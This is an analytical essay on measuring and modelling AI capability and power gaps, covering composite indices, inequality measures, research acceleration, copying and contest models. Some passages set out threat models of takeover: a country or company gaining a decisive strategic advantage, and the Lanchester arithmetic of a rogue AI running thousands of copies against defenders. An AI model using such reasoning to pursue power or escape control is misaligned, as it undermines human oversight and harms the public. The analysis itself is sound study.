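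A composite index combines many tests into one number. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with a formula much like Elo's, in which the benchmark takes the place of the opponent:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. As with Elo, the zero and the size of a point are conventions, so a model with an index of 150 is not 50 percent more capable than one with an index of 100. How much a ten-point lead matters in practice depends on the benchmark.

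The formula also explains how benchmarks can hide gaps. Take two models with capabilities of 5 and 7, and let a = 1:

| Benchmark difficulty | Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.6 points |
| 6 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 points |
| 12 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 points |

The gap in capability is the same in every row, but only the middle benchmark shows it clearly. If researchers keep using the easiest one as models improve, competitors will appear to converge whether or not they do. Real benchmarks often contain questions with wrong answer keys, which lowers the ceiling further and can hide a half-point difference. A composite index can correct for this only if it includes some benchmarks that are still hard. It also has the problem Russell raised about intelligence, because a single C can't describe both a search engine and a chess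 program.

### Inequality among many agents

When there are more than two agents, the Gini coefficient can summarise how unequal they are. It is the average difference between two agents picked at random (allowing the same agent to come up twice), divided by twice the mean. If four companies have 1, 1, 1 and 5 computing clusters, the average difference is 1.5 and the mean is 2, so the coefficient is 1.5/4 = 0.375. If all four double their clusters, the coefficient stays at 0.375 even though the largest company's lead has grown from 4 clusters to 8.

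The Gini coefficient divides by the mean, so it requires a scale with a true zero, which Elo ratings don't have. Two players rated 1000 and 1400 would have a Gini coefficient of 0.083. Adding 1000 points to both ratings doesn't change the predicted results of their games, but it lowers the coefficient to 0.045.

Economists also use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of each agent's squared share of the total. Suppose two of the three small companies close, leaving one company with 1 cluster and one with 5. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.375 to 0.333, while the HHI rises from 0.44 to 0.72. If the last small company also closes, the HHI reaches its maximum of 1, but the Gini coefficient drops to zero because it only measures inequality among the companies that remain. The Gini coefficient is therefore a poor warning sign for a takeover that eliminates the weaker parties.

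The two measures also give different results on real data. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to map business ties such as investments, partnerships and sales among 3,677 companies involved in AI. The Gini coefficient was 0.835, and the best-connected tenth of companies accounted for 80 percent of the ties. The HHI was only 0.020, the same as if 51 companies held equal shares of the ties, but still about 72 times what it would be if all 3,677 did. Investment ties had a slightly higher Gini coefficient than data ties (0.780 versus 0.764), but data ties had more than twice the HHI (0.026 versus 0.012), partly because they involved far fewer companies.

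Even the direction of the trend depends on the measure. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, and report that the Gini coefficient, the top tenth's share and 1/HHI have all trended roughly upward. The first two support their conclusion, but 1/HHI is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI, so a rise in it, taken literally, means concentration is falling. The data also count reported relationships rather than money, and the search started from 36 large model providers, so coverage is best around them.

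### Shares of resources and shares of power

Political scientists have long tried to measure gaps in power between countries. The Composite Index of National Capability, from the Correlates of War project, averages a country's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. By this index, China had overtaken the United States by the early 2000s. The index is zero-sum because all countries' scores add up to 1, so one country's score can rise only if another's falls, even if every country has become better able to supply and defend itself.

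The political scientist Michael Beckley objected in 2018 that such indices count gross resources. A populous country must use much of what it produces to feed, police and protect its people. Nineteenth-century China had a larger economy than Britain but lost two wars to it. Beckley proposed multiplying a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person, as a rough proxy for the resources left over.

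Suppose country A has 1,000 people who produce 10 units each, and country B has 100 people who produce 60 each. A's total output is 10,000 and B's is 6,000, so A leads by two-thirds. Beckley's measure, which multiplies total output by output per person, gives A 100,000 and B 360,000, so B leads by 3.6 to 1. The formula does not subtract any costs, so it is best understood as a rule of thumb. Beckley found that it predicted the winners of past wars and disputes better than GDP or the Composite Index did.

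Proposals to measure national power in AI also mostly count gross resources. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) sketches four still-notional measures modelled on air power: the computing power available to run AI agents, how well a country keeps pace with new generations of leading models, the breadth of its capability across the last three generations, and the total number of leading models it has had. Morriss would say that counting computing power this way risks the vehicle fallacy of equating power with the resources behind it.

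Voting shows why a share of resources is not the same as a share of power. Suppose three shareholders, A, B and C, have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) defines the Banzhaf index by counting how often each player is critical, meaning that a winning coalition would lose without them.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
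|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A is critical three times, and B and C once each. Dividing by the total of five gives A 60 percent of the power, and B and C 20 percent each. B has 49 times as many votes as C but the same power, because either one can give A the votes it needs to win, and B and C cannot win without A.

Small transfers of votes can change this greatly. If A gives C one vote, the totals become 49, 49 and 2, so any two shareholders can win together and each has a third of the power. If C instead gives its only vote to A, A has 51 votes and all the power.

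The Shapley-Shubik index measures how often each shareholder brings a coalition to 51 when shareholders join one at a time, across every possible order. A does so in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so A has 67 percent of the power and B and C have 17 percent each. Both indices give B and C equal power, but they differ on the size of A's lead. Neither accounts for who is willing to work with whom. If B and C both refused to deal with A, nobody could pass anything. Abeltino and colleagues add that these indices were designed for single votes and work poorly for companies that own shares in one another.

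An agent's power can come from its position as well as its size. Abeltino and colleagues give the example of a country that used to trade with two partners and now relies on one. Its total trade may be the same, but the remaining partner now has more power over it. In Cen and colleagues' data, Google has the most ties, but the chip manufacturer TSMC scores highest on a measure of how far upstream a supplier is. A count of ties would miss TSMC's importance to companies that need its chips.

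### Power between groups in society

A broader measure would cover the gaps between companies, governments and everyone else. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose one that starts from pairs of actors, following Dahl. For each pair, they want to record:

- the bases of A's power over B, such as data or money
- the means by which A uses them, such as funding research
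- the scope, or the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect
- the degree, or how much A changes the probability of each response
- the cost to A of exerting influence
- the cost to B of complying or refusing

For example, a technology company (A) might use its money (a base) to fund a university's laboratory (B), which makes the laboratory more likely to study some topics than others. Counting the pairs gives the number of actors subject to A's power, which Dahl's followers call its domain. Kim and colleagues start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. These form 12 directed relationships, since governments' power over companies differs from companies' power over governments. If each relationship has six entries, there are 72 in total.

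One proposal for measuring power treats the search for a single absolute number for an actor's total power as futile. It would instead publish a profile of each actor, an assessment of each relationship and a report explaining the details. The method allows the relationships to be added up, but the dimensions may not be comparable. Suppose a company scores 80 for bases and 50 for means, while a government scores 40 and 90. With equal weights, they tie at 65. The company leads by 68 to 60 if bases get 60 percent of the weight, and the government leads by 70 to 62 if means do.

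The index doesn't exist yet. The paper covers the first of the ten steps that a standard handbook recommends for building an index, developing a theoretical framework. For the later steps, including choosing data and weights, Kim and colleagues suggest the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each one. They think the largest disparities are between the technology sector and the other groups, but they base this judgement on trends such as private investment, not on index scores. A related project, the AI Pluralism Index, is further along. Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reports pilot results on how much AI providers let the people they affect shape their systems.

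Kim and colleagues limit their index to episodes in which someone exercises power-over. This makes it easier to collect evidence, but it leaves out much of what worries people about AI. The index would not include a company's ability to switch off a hospital's software if the company never used it. Kim and colleagues also do not want to eliminate every disparity, since governments, for example, should have more power than companies to make regulations.

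### Inequality between people's AI agents

People who use AI agents to negotiate, apply for jobs or deal with officials may do better or worse depending on which agents they have. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) divides this inequality into differences in availability, quality and quantity. Availability includes whether an agent is on sale, whether someone can afford it and whether they know how to use it. Quality covers intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition. An aggressive agent may be good at haggling and bad at customer service, so which of two agents is better can depend on the job.

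Sharp and colleagues expect that falling prices could make intelligent agents widely available while a few companies still control the databases and software that agents need to act. The number of agents also matters, since several limited agents may outperform a better one if they work in different ways. If they are too similar, extra copies mostly duplicate one another's work. Simply counting agents would then overstate their owner's advantage, much as counting people can overstate a country's power.

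*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents differ from earlier technologies in two ways. A person with many agents is more like the manager of a workforce than the owner of a better tool, and agents can compete with each other directly. The paper cites early evidence that weaker agents predictably lose when they negotiate with stronger ones. It leaves open whether this is more troubling than existing inequality, and suggests that agents could also reduce online platforms' power over their users.

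Researchers still lack good measures of the gaps between agents. Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking how many people use agents at each income level and in each region, how far free agents fall behind paid ones on standard tests, and how agents of different quality perform against each other in controlled contests. The contests come closest to measuring a gap in power, because a small difference in test scores could decide a negotiation or have no effect on it.

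One proposal, "universal basic agency", would guarantee everyone a reasonably good agent, even if some people had better ones. This would help most where the result depends on how capable a person's own agent is. For example, a tenant whose agent can fill in a benefits form gets the benefit however good other people's agents are. But the guaranteed agent may not be enough when the same tenant negotiates rent with a landlord's agent, because the result depends on the gap between the two agents.

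### Counting inequality as a loss

A measure can also include a judgement about how much inequality matters. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of total human power that an AI system would try to increase. They start from the success-based measure of one person's power that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared with empowerment, in which a sure choice among k goals counts as log2 k bits. They then combine everyone's power:

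P = −log2 (the sum over all people of 2^(−ξI))

I is a person's power in bits, and ξ is a number above zero that controls how strongly the formula penalises inequality. With ξ = 1 and 4 bits to divide between two people, the results are:

| Power of each person | Number of options | Total human power, P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 4 and 4 | 1.00 |
| 1 bit and 3 bits | 2 and 8 | 0.68 |
| 0 bits and 4 bits | 1 and 16 | −0.09 |

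The penalty comes from the term each person contributes inside the formula, −2^(−I), which is −1 at 0 bits, −0.5 at 1 bit and −0.25 at 2 bits. The first bit raises a person's contribution by 0.5, the second by 0.25 and the third by 0.125, so a bit adds more to the total when it goes to someone who has few. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the earlier version of the proposal, describes this in terms of options. If one person loses one of a large number of options, making up for it takes at least two extra options for someone with the same number, or at least five for someone with twice as many.

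The curve also protects a person's last choice. Reducing someone from 1 bit to none costs 0.5. One other person who starts with 1 bit can never make up for this, because even unlimited power would raise their contribution by no more than 0.5. Heitzig and Potham prove that, in general, the gains of k other people who start with 1 bit each cannot compensate for the loss if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, this protects a person against the gains of only one other. If two people each went from 1 bit to slightly more than 2, their gains would outweigh the loss. Protecting everyone against the combined gains of 8 billion others would require a ξ of about 33. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but in a large population a low ξ gives an individual little protection.

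They expect that an AI system with this objective would usually divide resources equally between two people. It would favour one only if power rose much faster than resources, for instance if a small amount of money were useless but a large amount could buy control of a company. The experiment in the earlier paper could not test this because it had only one human. In all five training runs, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the human's way, without knowing where the human wanted to go.

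The formula penalises gaps between people but leaves out the AI system's own power. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a system that does research and tells people what it finds. If only the system can understand some of the results, it may gain more power than the people do. P would still rise because people would have gained some power, even as the gap between them and the system grew.

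## How a lead in capability grows or shrinks

AI developers improve at different speeds and copy from one another, so a lead may be much larger or smaller a year from now. METR's latest estimate of the overall pace is that time horizons on its tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The same paper reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

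### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose a follower has a horizon of 10 hours and is three months behind the leader. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the leader's is 2^(3/3.6) = 1.78 times as long, or about 18 hours. At that pace the ratio stays at 1.78, but the difference grows from about 8 hours to about 79 in a year.

If the leader doubles every 3 months instead, the ratio after t months is

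1.78 × 2^(t/3 − t/3.6)

| Months from now | Follower | Leader doubling every 3.6 months | Leader doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 18 hours (ratio 1.78) | 18 hours (ratio 1.78) |
| 6 | 32 hours | 57 hours (ratio 1.78) | 71 hours (ratio 2.24) |
| 12 | 101 hours | 180 hours (ratio 1.78) | 285 hours (ratio 2.83) |

If the speeds were the other way round, the follower would catch up in 15 months.

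When the speeds differ, there are two ways to measure how far behind the follower is. At the end of the year in the last column, the follower has reached the level the leader had 4.5 months earlier, but it needs another 5.4 months to reach the leader's present level. *How far behind are open models?* calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. Most published lags are backward-looking, since nobody knows the forward-looking gap until the follower catches up.

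The same lag in months is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. A leader that is three months ahead is 1.35 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every seven months, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. If a follower cuts its lag from six months to four while the doubling time falls from 7.2 months to 3.6, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's still rises from 1.78 to 2.16.

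The trend in METR's time horizons looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons were less certain, because one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

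### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer can use its best model to help build the next one. If better models give more help, the developer in front speeds up more than its rivals and its lead widens.

The best outside evidence on how much models help with AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR see internal training data, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent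 further acceleration.

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than twice the research labour, according to a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training methods use that power. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because it is unclear how much of the speed-up came from AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

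Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight,

speed of improvement in methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power held fixed, doubling the speed of research takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour every month. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is ten times the labour, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in a day. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of 12 times.

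Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three stages: a better model supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces a better model. If a 10 percent improvement leads to a further 12 percent improvement, progress accelerates even without more computing power. If it leads to only 8 percent, each round adds less than the one before.

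Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. The second stage is less certain, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs. He concludes that it "still could go either way", but expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if the loop does not accelerate.

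Research also requires judgement, which is harder to train because nobody can check the answers automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's tasks with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This comparison casts doubt on the projections, but less on the finding about Anthropic, which concerns the company's overall pace of progress.

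METR's result is about one company's speed, so it doesn't show that Anthropic is increasing its lead over any other developer. But if every developer doubled its speed while the lags in months stayed the same, each ratio would be squared, so a lead of 1.78 would become 3.17.

### Revenue, computing power and secrecy

A company that earns more from its models can buy more computing power to train better ones. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year, and that of Anthropic, the smaller company, tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's roughly triples each year. Reinvested revenue can therefore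 help a challenger overtake a leader just as easily as it can help a leader stay ahead.

Secrecy protects a lead more directly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This makes competitive sense, since a rival that learned which methods worked could skip the experiments that failed. The redactions also mean that outsiders have to take some of METR's reasoning on trust.

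### How followers catch up

Followers can shrink a lead by copying methods that the leader had to discover. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI announced it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power, and that alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques to make R1, which matched an early version of o1 after 4.3 months.

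When a developer sells access to a model, customers can copy some of its abilities by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. Open-weight models help developers who are behind even more, because anyone can download and modify them.

People also spread knowledge when they change employers or take bribes, but this may not last. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would drop sharply once AI systems did all the sensitive research, because no human would know the secrets. The commenter thinks preventing leaks by AI systems would be much easier than preventing leaks by a whole industry of people.

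Diminishing returns also help followers. If each doubling of capability takes more research than the last, a follower with the same number of researchers progresses faster than the leader, because it is still working on easier problems.

A small calculation shows how much copying matters. Take the earlier case in which the leader doubles every 3 months and the follower's own research gives a doubling every 3.6. The leader gains about 0.056 doublings a month on the follower. Now suppose that copying closes a fraction c of the remaining gap each month. The gap stops changing when these two effects cancel out:

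gap in doublings = 0.056 / c

If copying closes 10 percent of the gap each month, the lead settles at 0.56 doublings, which makes the leader about 1.5 times as capable as the follower. If secrecy cuts copying to 2 percent a month, the leader ends up nearly 7 times as capable. The lead eventually stops growing in both cases, even though the leader's own research is always faster. It can keep growing indefinitely only if the leader's speed advantage increases with the lead, or if copying stops almost entirely.

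### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought asks whether an advantage could grow this way through trade and investment alone, without a war. Such growth could produce a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world against all opposition.

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. Forethought expects this to end after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI that can automate both mental and physical work. Countries could then turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Larger economies would grow faster:

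Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting size, and k determines how strongly growth depends on size. With k = 0.01 and t in years, a country that starts at 2 initially grows 2 percent a year, and one that starts at 1 grows 1 percent. After 25 years their economies are 4 and 1.33, so the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 3. The ratio is 6 after 40 years and 51 after 49 years. The formula gives the larger country an infinite economy in year 50, so it can only describe growth up to some physical limit. Forethought notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

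Trade complicates the argument because the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, and the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is possible, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and the United States and its allies already produce more than half. The leader would also have to give up some trade and rebuild supply chains that cross many borders, but this loss and disruption might seem small if its economy were doubling every few weeks.

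Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. If American AI systems taught workers in a German factory to build better robots, American companies might earn a great deal, but the robots and the machines that make them would be in Germany. To prevent that, the American government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to block copying. Such an effort could happen if a small group took over the government, or if a bloc of allies extended today's export controls on AI chips.

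Members of such a bloc might also worry that a smaller bloc within it would later outgrow them. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

For a single company, Forethought considers the idea unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, worth about $400 trillion in total. If it started with $1 trillion of machines that could copy themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If the machines took a year to double, it would have only $1.7 trillion, and its rivals might have caught up in AI by then. Forethought first estimated a doubling time of about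 a year, but later considered faster doubling more plausible if AI software improved rapidly first.

Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention, which other countries might well consider if they saw themselves becoming irrelevant. Seizing resources in space could matter even without a runaway economy, because a country that claimed most of the solar system's energy during a temporary lead could keep that share after others caught up in technology.

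### The gaps at the end of 2026

The public record so far looks more like a race with constant copying than a runaway lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a common index and counts the days since a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

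Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, then drops suddenly, so a single measurement can mislead. Epoch AI earlier estimated the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on its capability index. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months, or 8 points.

Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten.

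The choice of test matters even more in comparisons between the United States and China. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3 percent by October. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a July hacking test by the American and British governments, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent. An expert interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations that month thought Kimi K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model, so a poor choice of competitor doesn't explain the low score.

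The leading American companies are closer to each other in capability. *The Epoch Brief* reported in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's next-best model (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Mowshowitz points out that including Anthropic's internal models raises the estimated speed-up in its progress from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. The gap between internal and public models may not always be large. dprkay (2026), an anonymous reader of METR's graph, found in *dprkay's Shortform* that two internal versions differed from public models of the same date by about three weeks' worth of progress. That is only two data points, and the companies also have far more computing power to run their models.

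### An ability that few hold

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws have always been in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the newer American post-quantum cryptography standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies described no immediate threat to the public.

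Both companies told the American government first, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They now plan to move to the new standards themselves in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

For now, this gives a very small group of people an ability that could affect almost everyone who uses the internet. But two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, so keeping the methods secret may not stop others from finding them. Rivals also learn from the announcement that there is something to find, as they did from OpenAI's graph for o1, though this time the announcement does not name the algorithms.

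The companies have just under seven months to meet their deadline. If the ability to find such flaws spread as quickly as hacking skills have, open-weight models might have it four to seven months after the first public closed model did. The two companies would then be reasonably well protected, but an organisation that took several years to replace its encryption would not be. Mathematical ability may spread more slowly or more quickly than hacking skills, and nobody outside the companies knows when that four-to-seven-month period began.

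AISI calls this kind of lag "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards. A lead can therefore protect people outside the leading companies, as long as those companies share what they find with defenders and the defenders use the time.

### What pacing would do to the gaps

Some people in the industry want to slow development down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also proposed outside testing, evaluators inside the companies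 and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

The effect of a pause on the gap between laboratories depends on who has to wait. If only the leader stopped for 75 days, a three-month lead would shrink to about two weeks. In practice it would shrink less, because the leader's staff could keep working with older models. If every laboratory had to pause on reaching the same level, the lag would shrink during the leader's pause but return to three months after the follower's. The ratio between leader and follower could still be smaller afterwards. If pacing lengthened everyone's doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2, a three-month lag would mean a ratio of 1.33 instead of 1.78.

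Developers outside the agreement would gain on those inside it. A developer that starts six months behind and continues to double every 3.6 months, while the leaders double every 7.2, would catch up in a year. It would probably take longer if much of its progress came from copying, since there is less to copy as the gap closes. Anthropic and OpenAI cite a related warning from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a strong argument for making any agreement international, as the open letter proposes, and for keeping waits shorter than the lead they reduce.

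Pacing would do more to limit the gap between AI and society, which Sienicki and Sienicki define as AI systems' capabilities minus people's capacity to control them. Suppose a hospital network needs a year to replace its encryption. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, attackers' tools could be ten times as capable by the time it finishes. If capability doubles every 7.2 months, they would be about three times as capable. The network does the same work in both cases, but it faces much weaker attackers when capability doubles more slowly.

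A wait helps only if somebody uses the time. Evaluators could test the new model, companies could fix the flaws they find, and governments could decide whether the next training run should go ahead. Amodei's wait would delay only a model's work on its successor, so by itself it would not stop a company from using the model for other things that outsiders cannot yet do. Evaluators inside the company could tell the public about some of these uses, though at Anthropic, METR could publish only what the company did not redact.

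## How a capability gap decides who gets their way

A lead in capability gives an actor control only if that actor can win when others resist. Economists study such conflicts with contest success functions, formulas that calculate each side's chance of winning from what each side commits. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe uses including tournaments, lobbying, armed conflict and sport.

### From strength to odds

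The usual version, which comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, depends on the ratio between the two sides:

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

Here a and b are the two sides' strengths, and p is the chance that the side with strength a wins. The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage is. A side that is twice as strong as the other wins 67 percent of the time if m is 1, 80 percent if m is 2, and 94 percent if m is 4. Multiplying both strengths by the same number doesn't change the odds. If money were all that mattered in a lawsuit, spending £2 million against £1 million would give the same odds as spending £20 million against £10 million.

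Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative that depends on the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − b)))

The number k determines how much each unit of difference counts. With m = 1 in the ratio form and k = 0.1 in the difference form, the stronger side's chances are:

| Strengths | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 67% | 73% |
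| 40 and 20 | 67% | 88% |
| 80 and 40 | 67% | 98% |
| 120 and 110 | 52% | 73% |

Both forms support the claim that only the gap matters, but they measure the gap differently. If both sides grow at the same rate, the weaker side's chances stay the same in the ratio form but steadily get worse in the difference form. If AI systems and the institutions that control them both became ten times as capable, that would be no cause for alarm under the ratio form but serious cause for alarm under the difference form.

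The two forms are closely related. Elo's chess formula uses the difference between two ratings, but it becomes the ratio form with m = 1 if a player's strength is defined as 10^(rating/400). The choice between the forms is therefore partly a choice of units, and only results from real contests can show which units predict who wins. Neither formula comes from data on conflicts between people and AI systems.

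Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit battles on open ground where both sides are well informed and weapons don't wear out. The difference form suits conflicts with places to hide, poor information and a winner who gets tired or distracted. It also leaves something for a side that doesn't fight at all. In one of his examples, with k = 0.04, the two sides are equally good at fighting, so the result depends entirely on how much each wants to win. The prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more commits about 66 units of effort, and the other does best by giving up but still keeps about 7 percent of the prize, since victors rarely manage to find and take everything.

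### Numbers against quality

An army can be stronger because it has better fighters or because it has more of them. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how quality trades off against numbers in his 1916 book *Aircraft in Warfare*. Airminded's *The air strategist as business guru* (2006) explains the reasoning. In hand-to-hand combat, soldiers can fight only when they are next to an enemy, so an army's strength is proportional to its size. With long-range weapons, everyone can fight at once, so an army's strength is proportional to the square of its size.

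The square comes from two equations. Suppose army 1 has n₁ soldiers, each of whom puts c₁ enemies out of action per minute, and army 2 has n₂ soldiers with an effectiveness of c₂. Then

army 1's losses per minute = c₂ × n₂

army 2's losses per minute = c₁ × n₁

Watkins follows Lanchester in calling the armies equally strong if they lose the same proportion of their soldiers each minute. This happens when c₂n₂/n₁ = c₁n₁/n₂, or c₁n₁² = c₂n₂². An army's strength is therefore its soldiers' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number. An army with twice as many soldiers can match opponents who are each up to four times as effective.

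Under the law, an army also does better if it fights its enemies separately. Suppose an army of 500 fights two armies of 250, one after the other, and all the soldiers are equally good. The larger army has 433 soldiers left after the first battle (√(500² − 250²)) and 354 after the second. In hand-to-hand combat, the two smaller armies together would have been an even match for it.

The Strategist's *Geek of the week* applies the square law to an air war over Taiwan simulated by the research organisation RAND. American and Taiwanese aircraft were on average 4.7 times as effective as Chinese ones, but China still won in a great many of the simulations. Its missiles had closed so many bases that it flew 3.7 times as many sorties as its opponents on the first day. Under the square law, that advantage in numbers can offset a nearly 14-fold disadvantage in effectiveness.

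This matters for AI because a company can run many copies of the same model. Suppose 1,000 copies, each half as effective as a human expert, compete with 100 experts. The copies are ahead by 50 to 1 under the square law, but by only 5 to 1 under the hand-to-hand law. The square law fits better when every copy can act against every target, as when many copies probe the same company's network for a way in. The hand-to-hand law better suits cases where agents pair off, as in most negotiations. Copies also share weaknesses in a way soldiers don't, so a single software patch could stop all of them at once.

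The same arithmetic can work against a rogue system. If it ran 10,000 copies of itself and the defenders ran a million copies of a weaker model, each rogue copy would have to be 10,000 times as effective to match the defenders. If the square law applies, controlling more computing power could matter more than having the best model.

Hirshleifer points out that chance plays no role in Lanchester's equations, so the stronger army always wins. The ratio form makes the same prediction when m grows without limit.

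### When the weaker side fights harder

Contest success functions take each side's effort as given, but people choose how much effort to make. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that weaker sides often narrow the gap with stronger ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the struggle. The stronger side has more to gain from productive work.

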